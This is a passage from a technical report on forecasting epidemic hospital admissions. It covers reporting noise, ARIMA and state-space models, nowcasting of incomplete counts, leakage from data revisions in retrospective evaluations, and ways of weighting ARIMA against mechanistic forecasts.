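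Differencing makes the problem worse because each growth rate contains the errors of two counts. In the hospital model, with φ = 0.6 and σ = 0.15, an independent error of 5% in every weekly count lowers the estimate of φ to about 0.46 in a long record, and an error of 10% lowers it to 0.20. After weekly counts of 100, 130 and 165, the model with φ = 0.20 would predict 175 admissions four weeks later. With the same 10% error, the best linear forecast from the last two counts would be 193. Using φ = 0.6 would give 225, which would be the right forecast only if the counts contained no error.

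### When a moving-average term repairs the damage

Substituting the first equation into the second shows what kind of series the noise produces. If y is now the reported deviation,

y(t) − φ y(t−1) = ε(t) + v(t) − φ v(t−1)

The right-hand side is correlated with its own value one week earlier, because both contain v(t−1), but not with any older value. A first-order moving-average term has the same property, so an AR(1) series plus noise is an ARMA(1,1) series. Schuurman and colleagues credit Granger and Morris (1976) with the general result that adding noise to a series with p autoregressive terms gives a series with p autoregressive and p moving-average terms.

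In the example with φ = 0.9, the moving-average coefficient is θ = −0.41. A model with both terms recovers the true φ, and the analyst can then work out how noisy the reports are:

variance of observation noise = −θσ²/φ

Here σ² is the variance of the combined innovations, which is 0.44 when the whole series has a variance of 1. The formula gives a noise variance of 0.41 × 0.44/0.9 = 0.20, or 20% of the total.

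Adding the moving-average term improves the estimate of the autoregressive coefficient much more than it improves the forecast. The typical error four weeks ahead is 0.89 standard deviations of the series for the AR(1) and 0.84 for the ARMA(1,1). Even a forecaster who knew the true current level would have an error of 0.81, because the epidemic will change and the future report will also contain noise. Leaving out the moving-average term is a mistake, but a better model can remove only a small part of the error that noise causes.

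A moving-average term can account for reporting noise only under certain conditions. A differenced model needs more than one such term, since an ARIMA(1,1,0) observed with noise becomes an ARIMA(1,1,2). For an AR(1) observed with noise, θ must have the opposite sign to φ and be smaller in size, so a model with φ = 0.6 and θ = 0.3 cannot be an AR(1) plus noise. As the noise grows, θ approaches −φ and the two terms nearly cancel, so the moving-average term is hardest to estimate when the reports are noisiest. For example, if φ were 0.9 and only 20% of the variance were signal, θ would be −0.78.

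Observation noise is hard to estimate from short series. Schuurman and colleagues simulated series of 100 observations and fitted a model with an explicit noise term by maximum likelihood. In 10% to 55% of cases, depending on the settings, the software estimated one of the model's two variances, usually that of the observation noise, as exactly zero. This still happened in almost 30% of series with 200 observations and almost 13% with 500, which is nearly ten years of weekly counts. A researcher could easily conclude from such a result that the data contained no noise. Bayesian estimation did better with 100 observations.

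### What a state-space model adds

A state-space model keeps the two kinds of noise in separate equations. Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, call them the process equation, which describes how the hidden true value changes, and the observation equation, which describes how the data depend on it. The two equations for x and the reported deviation above are already in this form. When both are linear with normal errors, an algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the hidden value. Each week it predicts the true value, compares the prediction with the new count and moves part of the way towards the count. The fraction it moves is the gain:

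gain = variance of the prediction / (variance of the prediction + variance of the noise)

Exponential smoothing is the simplest case. If the true log count is a random walk whose weekly changes have 0.9 times the variance of the observation noise, the Kalman gain, which is the fraction of each forecast error added to the estimate, settles at 0.6. This corresponds to an ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.4. If the forecast was 150 and the reported count is 165, the Kalman filter and the ARIMA model both estimate the true level at about 159.

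The state-space form is useful when some counts are less reliable than others. If a computer failure makes this week's report twice as uncertain as usual, its noise variance quadruples, the gain falls to 0.27 and the estimate falls to 154. If no report arrives, the gain is zero and the estimate stays at 150. With the standard ARIMA equation, the analyst would give the unreliable count its full weight of 0.6.

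The extra equation's parameters also have to be estimated. Auger-Méthé and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to determine some states or parameters, especially when the model is too complex. Outside evidence about the noise, such as an audit comparing reported admissions with patient records, helps.

### Noise that depends on the size of the count

Noise in counts usually changes with the average count, even when every event is recorded correctly, although we have so far treated it as the same size every week. If events happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count with a mean of 100 then has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean, and one with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, or 50%.

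Epidemic counts usually vary more than this, because cases occur in clusters and reports arrive in batches. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution allows for it with a variance of μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and a smaller k indicates more clustering. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Mean count | Poisson | Negative binomial, k = 25 |
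|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 54% |
| 25 | 20% | 28% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 20% |

At large counts, overdispersed noise is close to a constant percentage of the count, as an ARIMA model of log counts assumes. At small counts the percentage rises steeply, so a σ estimated mostly from high-count winter weeks makes the intervals for low-count summer weeks too narrow. A square-root transform would even out Poisson noise. The fourth root lies between the log and the square root, which may be why it has become popular in hospital forecasting. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it for daily admissions and cases.

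When counts are very low, no transformation works well. With a mean of 2, a Poisson count is zero about 14% of the time, and a normal 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 patients. Count models avoid this by forecasting the mean from past counts and placing a Poisson or negative binomial distribution around it. In this example, the Poisson interval is 0 to 5. The endemic-epidemic models of Held and colleagues use this approach. *A spatio-temporal autoregressive model for monitoring and predicting COVID infection rates* (Congdon, 2022) also models counts, for 144 English local authorities, and lets the strength of the autoregression vary by place and over time.

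Choosing the right distribution makes the forecast intervals sensible, but the forecast can still be uninformative. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting*, a 2026 study of respiratory disease in New Zealand, the 95% forecast intervals almost always included zero where zero counts were frequent.

Most count models also have only one noise term, so they treat reporting errors like real changes in cases. In the endemic-epidemic example with ρ = 0.8 and a weight of 0.6 on the latest week, 20 extra reported cases raise next week's forecast by about 10, even if the 20 were a clerical error. A count model in state-space form avoids this by making future cases depend on the hidden true number of cases, not the reported count.

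### Weekdays, corrections and changes in testing

Some reporting errors follow a steady weekly pattern, which a SARIMA model can handle by subtracting the previous week's value for the same day. This seasonal difference contains the observation noise of both days, so its noise has a standard deviation 41% larger than that of a single day. Subtracting the average of the last eight values for the same weekday would raise it by only 6%, but the seasonal difference adapts faster when the weekly pattern changes.

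Holidays distort the week-on-week comparison behind the SARIMA forecast. In the earlier daily example, there were 150 cases last Monday and 20% more cases this Sunday than the Sunday before, and the forecast for today was 177. If last Monday had been a public holiday on which laboratories reported only 50 cases, the forecast would be 59.

Agencies also change their reporting schedules. Reich and colleagues compared 224 model versions for California and 168 for Massachusetts on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, then tested the best ones on the following year. From July 2021 in Massachusetts and April 2022 in California, case counts by date of report were zero on every weekend and holiday, and models that had performed well became substantially worse. The researchers then replaced each run of zeros and the following day's catch-up count with their average, so that 0, 0 and 300 became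 three days of 100. They made this correction after seeing the test results, which they describe as a limitation. In real time, the correction also can't be made until the catch-up count arrives.

Deleting duplicate records can make a daily count negative. If an agency removes 40 duplicates on a day with 30 new cases, it reports −10. Replacing that value with the previous day's count lets the software run but leaves the 40 false cases in the earlier counts. If the agency publishes the dates on which the duplicates were entered, it is better to subtract them from those days.

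A gradual change in testing can hide an epidemic's growth. Suppose infections grow by 5% a week while the share that laboratories detect falls by 5% a week, perhaps because more people test at home. Reported cases stay almost flat, and an ARIMA model predicts them correctly for as long as both trends continue, but its forecast would mislead anyone who used it to track infections. An agency that wants to know how many people will need a hospital bed should forecast admissions directly.

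### When the latest week is incomplete

The most predictable reporting error occurs at the end of the series. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, distinguish the reference date, to which a count belongs, from the report date, on which it becomes available. Case counts usually rise after they are first published because late records keep arriving. This is called backfill. The figures for COVID-19 insurance claims with a reference date of 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to stabilise in most US states.

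Suppose the hospital network has complete counts of 100 and 130 for the first two weeks, but only 80% of the third week's 165 admissions have reached the database, so the analyst sees 132. Growth appears to have slowed from 30% to 1.5%, and the ARIMA(1,1,0) model forecasts 133 admissions next week instead of 190. The 20% shortfall in the data causes a 30% error in the forecast because the incomplete count lowers both the starting point and the estimated growth. The predicted plateau is 135 instead of 236, an error of 43%. If only 75% of the records had arrived, the count would have been 124, and the model would have forecast a decline while admissions were rising.

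The error caused by an incomplete latest count depends on how heavily the model relies on that count. If the count is 80% complete, the naive baseline's forecast is 20% too low. Exponential smoothing with θ = −0.4, which gives the latest count a weight of 0.6, is about 13% too low.

Early percentages can be too high or too low because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds. If hospitals report tests quickly and clinics slowly, the first figure for test positivity might be 30 out of 100 and the final one 60 out of 400. The first figure would make the epidemic look twice as intense as it was.

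Counting cases by report date avoids most backfill, since each day's count includes only the reports that arrived that day. But it mixes infections from different dates and adds the weekday effects of the reporting offices. Reich and colleagues compared counts by report date and by test date as extra inputs for forecasts of hospital admissions, in an idealised setting without reporting delays. The differences were small overall, but models that used counts by test date were less accurate at longer horizons and around the Omicron peak in January 2022, even though such counts should follow infections more closely.

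### Nowcasting as the remedy

The simplest nowcast divides the partial count by the share that has usually arrived by then. If past weeks were 80% complete at this stage, a count of 132 becomes an estimate of 165. With daily data, the analyst does this separately for each lag, because yesterday's count may be 40% complete while last Tuesday's is 95% complete.

The share of admissions reported so far is uncertain. If it has varied between 70% and 90%, the true total behind the 132 reported admissions could be between 147 and 189, and the ARIMA forecast for next week could be between 158 and 236, before allowing for unexpected changes in the epidemic. A forecast that starts from the single figure of 165 leaves out this uncertainty.

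The table compares five ways of treating the latest week in the hospital example. The last two rows assume a typical nowcast error of 10%. The last row combines the nowcast with the ARIMA forecast made a week earlier, 152 admissions, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two, as a Kalman filter would.

| Treatment of the latest week | Forecast for next week | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
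| Complete count, 165 | 190 | 142 to 255 |
| Reported count, 132, taken at face value | 133 | 99 to 179 |
| Left out | 167 | 96 to 291 |
| Scaled up to 165 | 190 | 124 to 293 |
| Nowcast combined with last week's forecast | 183 | 123 to 271 |

Treating the incomplete count as complete gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes 190, the model's forecast from complete data. Leaving the week out is safer and needs no information about delays, so it is reasonable when the agency has kept no record of past revisions. Of the three methods that allow for the count being incomplete, combining the two sources gives the narrowest interval.

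Practical systems estimate more than one average share. Tang and colleagues predict the final value with quantile regression, which estimates the percentiles of an outcome. Their inputs include the current partial figure, the day of the week, whether the report falls in the first week of a month, and the size of recent revisions. They use the word nowcasting only for the broader task of estimating the present from any available data, including data from other sources. Their method runs 10 to 100 times faster than existing ones, some of which use Bayesian models of the delay. They also had to choose how long to wait before treating a count as final. Waiting longer gives more accurate targets but means learning from older reporting habits, so they set a limit of 60 days.

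Nowcasts fail when reporting habits change. If hospitals suddenly send their records faster, dividing the latest count by the share that used to arrive by then gives an estimate that is too high. Some series are also revised irregularly. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, found that revisions to medical insurance claims were large but regular, whereas revisions to US case counts were frequent and unpredictable. On 19 October 2020, a correction that could not have been predicted from average delays removed a spike from the published case rates for the area around Charlotte, North Carolina, and changed the earlier values as well.

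### How much revisions have cost real forecasts

In *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) measured how much using preliminary data reduced forecast accuracy for the 2016–17 US influenza season. They forecast the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, nationally and in the ten US health regions, then repeated the forecasts with the final data. The mechanistic method was a compartmental model that updated its estimates with each new observation. The statistical method, which was not an ARIMA model, matched the current season to past ones. A third method combined eight models of both types.

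The official figures arrived about a week late, so all three methods used the same nowcast, based on online searches and similar data, as their one-week-ahead forecast. The nowcast's average error was 22% smaller with final data. Final data also improved the logarithmic score over all the targets, including the timing and height of the peak, by 8% for the mechanistic method, 3% for the statistical one and 4% for the combination. At two weeks ahead, final data reduced the mechanistic method's average error by 15% but increased the statistical method's by 1%, probably because the statistical method compared several recent weeks with past seasons and so relied less on the newest figure. These results cover one season, and an ARIMA model that extrapolates the latest growth rate might have lost more accuracy without final data.

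Nowcasts also improved the mechanistic method's forecasts more than the statistical method's. Without nowcasts, errors one to four weeks ahead were 24% to 40% larger for the mechanistic method and at most 6% larger for the statistical method.

*Reporting delays* (2023) reports that removing delays from first-wave COVID-19 data may cut forecast error by up to 50%. That is a best case from a period when reporting systems were new, but Delphi found no significant gain for COVID-19 in its experiment with final figures for 2024–25.

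Aygün and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that software written by a Google AI system forecast COVID-19 admissions for 2024–25 better than the CDC ensemble, with a mean WIS of 25.9 against 29.1, an improvement of 11%. The ensemble had used the counts available each week, while the new forecasts used the revised counts. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed.

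| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the last count hardly changed, the two sets of forecasts were equally good. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. The gain does not rise smoothly with the size of the revision, so other differences between the forecasts may have contributed. But without the leak, it is hard to explain why the advantage disappears when the data were right the first time. Bracher and Funk add that a revised version of the system, competing in real time in 2025–26, came first for all three diseases. The method was therefore still strong, although the leak had exaggerated the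 earlier result.

The same leak affects any ARIMA study that tests past forecasts on a finished series. Giving every model the revised data, as Banholzer and colleagues did, makes the comparison more even but not entirely fair, because models that depend heavily on the last count gain the most and will lose the most accuracy in real time. The remedy is to save what the agency published on each date. McDonald and colleagues trained their autoregression for each forecast date only on figures available that day, and it was still competitive with many of the leading COVID-19 case forecasters.

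Forecasters also need to account for reporting delays in extra inputs. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that leads the epidemic by two weeks but takes a week to reach the analyst, leaving only one week of warning.

### Which of these problems mechanistic models share

Mechanistic models use the same reports, so an incomplete week biases their estimates too. In the three-day renewal example, a reproduction number of 1 gave 80 expected new cases. If the true reproduction number is 1.2, there are 96 new cases, but with reports 80% complete the analyst sees only about 77. Dividing 77 by 80 gives an estimate of 0.96, which wrongly implies that the epidemic is shrinking. Weekend effects, changes in testing and overdispersion cause similar errors.

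The bias in φ is less of a problem for renewal models, because the analyst usually takes the generation-interval weights from other studies instead of estimating them from noisy counts. The noise instead makes the estimated reproduction number jump from day to day unless the analyst smooths it, and smoothing makes real changes slower to detect.

Mechanistic models also make it easier to identify where an error enters. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025) puts a compartmental model in state-space form, with one equation for transmission and another for the reports. *Modeling of Pneumococcal and Respiratory Syncytial Virus Pneumonia* (2026) describes how the second equation can link hospital admissions to new infections through a time lag and a reporting share. An analyst can add a similar equation to an ARIMA model, but the hidden quantity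 in that model is a smoother version of the count, not the number of infections, so the equation can't represent a lag between infection and admission.

Even when a model can include the reporting delay, the analyst may still model it poorly. In the 2016–17 influenza forecasts, data revisions reduced the mechanistic method's accuracy more than the statistical method's, whereas in Béchade and colleagues' simulated outbreaks the mechanistic model handled delayed inputs better.

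## When to give an ARIMA forecast less weight than a mechanistic one

The stronger reasons to prefer a mechanistic forecast to an ARIMA one concern facts that past counts do not contain, such as how many people are still susceptible or whether schools will close on Monday. A mechanistic model can include these facts, but someone has to supply them, and a wrong assumption can make the forecast worse than a plain extrapolation. Bad data are seldom reason enough to prefer a mechanistic forecast, because they harm both kinds of model.

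### An approaching peak

In the SIR model, the reproduction number is the basic reproduction number times the susceptible share of the population. With a basic reproduction number of 1.5 and 80% of people susceptible, it is 1.2, so 100 infections lead to 120 more. When the susceptible share falls to 60%, the reproduction number is 0.9, and 100 infections lead to only 90. The number of infected people starts to fall once the susceptible share drops below two thirds, even if people's behavior doesn't change.

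*Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales* (2026) describes the susceptible share in the SIR model as falling slowly at first, rapidly around the peak and hardly at all at the end. The reproduction number therefore changes quickly around the time a forecaster most needs to know it.

Suppose a city has one million people, 1% of infected people enter hospital, and each infection causes the next ones exactly a week later. In week 1 there are 20,000 new infections, after which 80% of the population is still susceptible. The table shows this epidemic without noise, along with three-week forecasts from the ARIMA(1,1,0) model with φ = 0.6.

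| Week of forecast | Susceptible share | Reproduction number | Admissions that week | Forecast for three weeks later | Actual admissions three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.12 | 279 | 334 | 345 |
| 4 | 72% | 1.08 | 313 | 359 | 336 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.02 | 337 | 367 | 310 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.97 | 345 | 355 | 271 |
| 7 | 61% | 0.92 | 336 | 325 | 227 |

In week 6 the reproduction number is already below 1, but admissions have not yet fallen, so the ARIMA forecast still rises slightly and is 31% too high. By week 7 admissions have fallen once and the forecast declines too, but it is 43% too high because the model projects a slowing decline, while the actual decline speeds up. The error is much smaller at short range. The one-week forecast made in week 6 is 350 admissions, 4% above the 336 that follow.

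ARIMA failed in the same way on real data from England's 2022–23 influenza season. Mellor, Christie and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models*, compared an automatically chosen ARIMA model with a model that fits smooth curves through time. Both used nine weeks of daily admissions to forecast the next two weeks. The ARIMA model did well early in the season, while growth was steady. It then overshot the late-December peak of about 1,000 patients a day and kept predicting too many admissions as they fell. For national forecasts 14 days ahead, its interval score was 176, of which 130 points were penalties for forecasting too high and 8 for forecasting too low.

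The smooth-curve model scored 108, with 49 points for forecasting too high. It has no equation for susceptible people either, and extends the latest growth rate for two weeks. Its forecasts turned down sooner because it estimated the national trend from 44 local areas together, and influenza does not peak everywhere at once. Mellor and colleagues chose the flexibility of the curves by testing them on the same season, which gave their model some advantage. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster who distrusts an ARIMA model near a peak has alternatives other than a mechanistic model.

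### Adding a peak to an ARIMA forecast

*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction called epimodulation, which adds a rough version of susceptible depletion to any forecast using one extra parameter. The paper calls this parameter θ, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the unrelated moving-average coefficient.

In the SIR model, the susceptible share equals its starting value times an exponential term that shrinks as infections accumulate. Epimodulation applies the same kind of term to the forecast counts. If f(h) is the original forecast h weeks ahead,

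adjusted f(h) = f(h) × exp(−κ × [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(h)])

The multiplier lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks faster when the forecast counts are large. For the hospital network with 100, 130 and 165 admissions, the ARIMA forecasts were 190, 207, 218 and 225. With κ = 0.0002 they become 183, 191, 193 and 190, so the forecast now peaks in the third week.

To estimate κ, the software applies the correction at every past forecast date with different values of κ and keeps the value with the smallest squared error. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the estimate stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, so the correction improved the forecasts before the second peak but had no effect before the first. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on earlier waves, which a new disease does not have.

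They tested it on US hospital admissions, using an automatically chosen ARIMA model for each state and territory. The table gives the reduction in the ARIMA model's mean absolute error.

| Forecasts | COVID-19, 2020–23 | Influenza, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Largest wave | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| One week ahead | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Four weeks ahead | 12.3% | 20.9% |

The "largest wave" row needs some care because Gibson and colleagues chose its periods afterwards. They used the Omicron wave, from 1 January to 1 March 2022, for COVID-19 and the four months from November 2022 for influenza. A forecaster in December 2021 could not have known that the biggest gain was about to come. The figures for all forecasts do not have this problem, since the correction ran throughout. Every region's ARIMA forecasts improved on average, though the benefit for COVID-19 shrank over the three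 years.

The test also measured only point forecasts for the ARIMA model, so it does not show whether the intervals improved. The formula adds up only the forecast counts and starts again from zero at every forecast date, so the same forecast and κ produce the same cut whether 10% or 60% of the population is immune. Gibson and colleagues themselves describe the method as a bias correction for forecasts that tend to overshoot, an error with several possible causes. Because the method can only lower a forecast, it does not help when an ARIMA model underestimates a surge.

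### A new variant or intervention

A new variant can spread for weeks while total admissions fall. Suppose the hospital network has 200 admissions a week, 180 from an old variant with a reproduction number of 0.9 and 20 from a new one with a reproduction number of 1.35. If infections again pass on after exactly a week, total admissions over the next six weeks are 189, 182, 180, 185, 196 and 217. An ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast made in the third week gives 178 for the sixth, 18% too low. A mechanistic model that tracks each variant separately could predict the rise as soon as laboratories had sequenced enough samples to estimate each variant's share.

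Interventions cause the same difficulty. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* points out that a model fitted to counts from part of a lockdown is unlikely to predict accurately once the lockdown ends. An ARIMA forecast of admissions may still be right for about the first week after the rules change, since most people admitted that week were infected before the change. After that, a mechanistic model has an advantage because an analyst can lower or raise the reproduction number from the date the government announces, although the size of the effect isn't known in advance.

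The argument that mechanistic models forecast better through such changes is stronger than the evidence for it. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 26 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Only three assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. One of those three was among the six entries that beat the naive baseline both nationally and by state, but three models are too few to show whether the assumption improves forecasts. It is still reasonable to give an ARIMA forecast less weight when a major change is certain and someone has a defensible estimate of its effect.

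### Longer horizons, short series and suspect data

A rule of thumb is to start giving an ARIMA forecast less weight on horizon alone at two weeks. Mechanistic models ranked higher at 14 days than at 7 in the simulated outbreaks of Béchade and colleagues, although the pattern was weaker in real data. Epimodulation improved COVID-19 forecasts about three times as much at four weeks as at one. Horizon matters because a longer forecast is more likely to include a turning point, such as a peak.

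Extra data on transmission extend the forecast horizon less than one might hope. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) evaluated forecasts of admissions to groups of English hospitals up to 14 days ahead, including some from models that used local cases as an input. In earlier studies, cases ran only about four to seven days ahead of admissions, so those models also needed forecasts of cases for the second week. Giving them the cases that later occurred improved the admissions forecasts, especially at longer horizons, but those figures are not available when a real forecast is made.

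*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19…*, which covered the second wave in Germany and Poland, concludes that social and political dynamics are a more fundamental obstacle than noisy data and limit predictability to rather short horizons. This applies to mechanistic models too, so at four weeks it often makes sense to widen the intervals as well as shift weight away from ARIMA.

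An ARIMA forecast deserves less weight than a mechanistic one when the series is short and the disease is well studied, because the mechanistic model can take parameter values from other studies, while the ARIMA model has to estimate its parameters from the series. For very small counts, a count model may do as well as a mechanistic one.

*Developing cholera outbreak forecasting through qualitative dynamics* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) is weak evidence for either mechanistic or statistical models, because it tests one series from one forecast date. The study fitted a cholera transmission model to 60 weeks of data from Malawi and used its predicted infections as an extra input to an ARIMA model. The average percentage error over the next 12 weeks fell from 10.5% to 4.1%, but two purely statistical models had errors of 1.9% and 1.1%. The plain ARIMA model was also a weak baseline, because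 its scores match those of a random walk with a constant trend. The data look like running totals, since the errors imply about 66,000 cases in each test week, roughly the highest value in the training data.

Unreliable recent data are a reason to give an ARIMA forecast less weight only if the mechanistic forecast depends less on those data. Incomplete counts can mislead a mechanistic model too, so the first step is to nowcast the latest weeks for both models. If that is impossible, a forecast that uses another source, such as wastewater, deserves more weight until the counts are complete.

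### When the mechanistic forecast is no better

Mechanistic models can get peaks badly wrong because the timing depends on numbers that early data barely constrain. Suppose three analysts look at the city in the first example after two weeks, when it has reported 200 admissions in the first week and 240 in the second. All three use the correct basic reproduction number and susceptible share, but they disagree about what share of infections lead to hospital admission.

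| Assumed share of infected people who enter hospital | Admissions predicted for week 3 | Week of predicted peak | Admissions at predicted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 271 | 4 | 283 |
| 1% (correct) | 279 | 6 | 345 |
| 2% | 284 | 9 | 470 |

If a smaller share of infections leads to hospital admission, each admission represents more infections, so susceptible people run out sooner. The three forecasts for week 3 differ by less than 5%, well within normal reporting noise, so another week of counts would not show which is right, even though their predicted peaks are five weeks apart. An antibody survey would help, but there may not be one early in an outbreak.

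*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* reports that, on simulated epidemics, errors in estimated growth accumulate over the forecast horizon and become larger near turning points. Models that overestimated growth predicted the peak too early, and models that damped transmission too much predicted it too late. Some of them missed the peak despite competitive average errors, so a good overall score does not guarantee a good forecast of the turning point.

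A mechanistic model can allow for this uncertainty with wide intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) tested one on two simulated epidemics, and its 50% intervals contained the observed peak at every horizon. Early in the growth phase, however, the upper limit of its 90% interval could reach four to six times the eventual count at the longest horizons, which would make the forecast of little use to a hospital. The estimated reproduction number also fell below 1 only at or shortly after the peak in observed cases. A model that tracks susceptible people can forecast a decline before it begins, but it still estimates current transmission from counts.

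Data from past seasons can narrow a mechanistic model's forecasts. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) combined an SIR model with historical trends in Santiago, Chile, and predicted the peak date at least two weeks ahead in every hospital. Its forecasts of the peak's size became reliable only after growth had accelerated and then begun to slow. A planner might therefore trust such a model earlier for the timing of the peak than for the number of beds needed.

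The largest record of real-time forecasts provides little support for either ARIMA or mechanistic models. Lopez and colleagues analysed 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the naive baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so nationally. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

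The teams generally forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Forecasts of a further increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. The results barely changed when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised counts or outliers, so unreliable data do not explain these failures. They could not attribute skill to any type of model, because the teams described their methods too briefly and changed them along the way. Gibson and colleagues report that epimodulation also improved the hub's own ensemble, which combined many kinds of models, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. This suggests that the ensemble had been overshooting too.

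Knowledge of the disease does not reliably improve a forecast either, as the six-state COVID-19 comparison and the simulated outbreaks showed. Meakin and colleagues took case forecasts from a mechanistic model based on the reproduction number, but replaced them with an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts in some cases. They did so when the mechanistic forecast was missing, when the upper limit of its 90% interval exceeded the local population, or when that limit was more than 1,000 times the latest count.

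### How to discount in practice

A forecaster can give an ARIMA forecast less weight without dropping it by taking a weighted average of it and another forecast at each percentile. For the hospital network three weeks ahead, the ARIMA median was 218, with a 95% interval of 98 to 486. If a mechanistic model gives a median of 170 and an interval of 110 to 290, putting 30% of the weight on ARIMA gives a combined median of 184 and an interval of 106 to 349. Meakin and colleagues averaged three forecasts this way with equal weights. Each forecast was the best in some situations and the worst in others, but the average was the most accurate overall and the most consistent.

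Unequal weights usually come from recent scores. Frutos and colleagues used

weight of a model = exp(−a × its relative WIS) / (sum of the same term over all models)

where the relative WIS compares the model with the naive baseline and a controls how strongly the weights favour good scores. With a = 0 all models count equally. With a = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 receives 73% of the weight and one with 1.0 receives 27%, if there are only two. The researchers chose the value of a that would have worked best over the previous two, four or six weeks, and allowed no model more than 30%. They then combined the weighted forecasts as either a mean or a median.

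The table compares some of these trained ensembles with the CDC's plain median of the same teams' influenza forecasts. Values below 1 mean that training helped.

| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, two weeks of scores, national | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Median, two weeks of scores, national | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, six weeks of scores, national | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
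| Median, two weeks of scores, states and territories | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The ensemble version that performed best nationally in 2024–25 would have performed very badly two years earlier. For states and territories, the median trained on two weeks of scores beat the plain median every season, by 3% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still suggest that the plain median may be the better choice until one trained version performs consistently. Lopez and colleagues also found that the trained ensemble did not beat the median for COVID-19 cases.

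A model's recent accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy next week. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that the best weights for combining models, calculated in hindsight, changed substantially from week to week. The problem is worse near a peak, because an ARIMA model scores well during steady growth, so a formula based on recent scores gives it the most weight just before the growth ends.

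Scoring each model separately at each horizon lets an ARIMA model keep a high weight for next week and a lower one for week four. Frutos and colleagues averaged the scores over all horizons, which hides that difference. The weights can also depend on the phase of the epidemic. Forecasters have done this for influenza since at least *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (2017), where the weights vary with observed features of the season.

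Béchade and colleagues tested weighting models by epidemic phase on their simulated outbreaks. They sorted forecast dates into five groups by the current reproduction number and weighted the five best-ranked models in each group by the inverse of their average rank. Ranks differed greatly between phases. The mechanistic SEIR-Mob model was the best of all 14 when the reproduction number was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when the number was between 1.2 and 3. The vector autoregression showed the opposite pattern. On simulated data, the phase-based ensemble had the best WIS rank overall, just ahead of the median ensemble.

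On real 2020 data from five countries, the order reversed. At 14 days, the median ensemble had an average WIS rank of 0.10 (0 is best), compared with 0.24 for the phase-based ensemble. The median ensemble's average percentage error was 27%, compared with 48% for ARIMA. The phase-based ensemble won 40% of the individual 14-day forecasts, so phase-based weighting may still have value. However, its weights came from simulated outbreaks, and using it requires estimating the reproduction number from recent, incomplete data.

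Newer schemes update the weights as the epidemic unfolds. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* combined ten models, including ARIMA, SIR and SEIR, over three US waves. It gave more weight to models that had recently done well and kept some weight on the others. The best versions had the lowest average weighted interval score (WIS), but they improved the intervals more clearly than the point forecasts, and simple averages of the models were still competitive in several settings. The study used final data, so it did not test how data revisions would affect the weights.

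Disagreement between the models is useful information. For each date, Béchade and colleagues compared the spread of the 14 forecasts, as a percentage of their mean, with the error of the median ensemble a week later, and found a correlation of 0.51. The error was usually small when the forecasts agreed, but could be small or large when they disagreed. If the ARIMA and mechanistic forecasts for week three are far apart, a forecaster should therefore publish a wider range and explain which assumption causes the difference.

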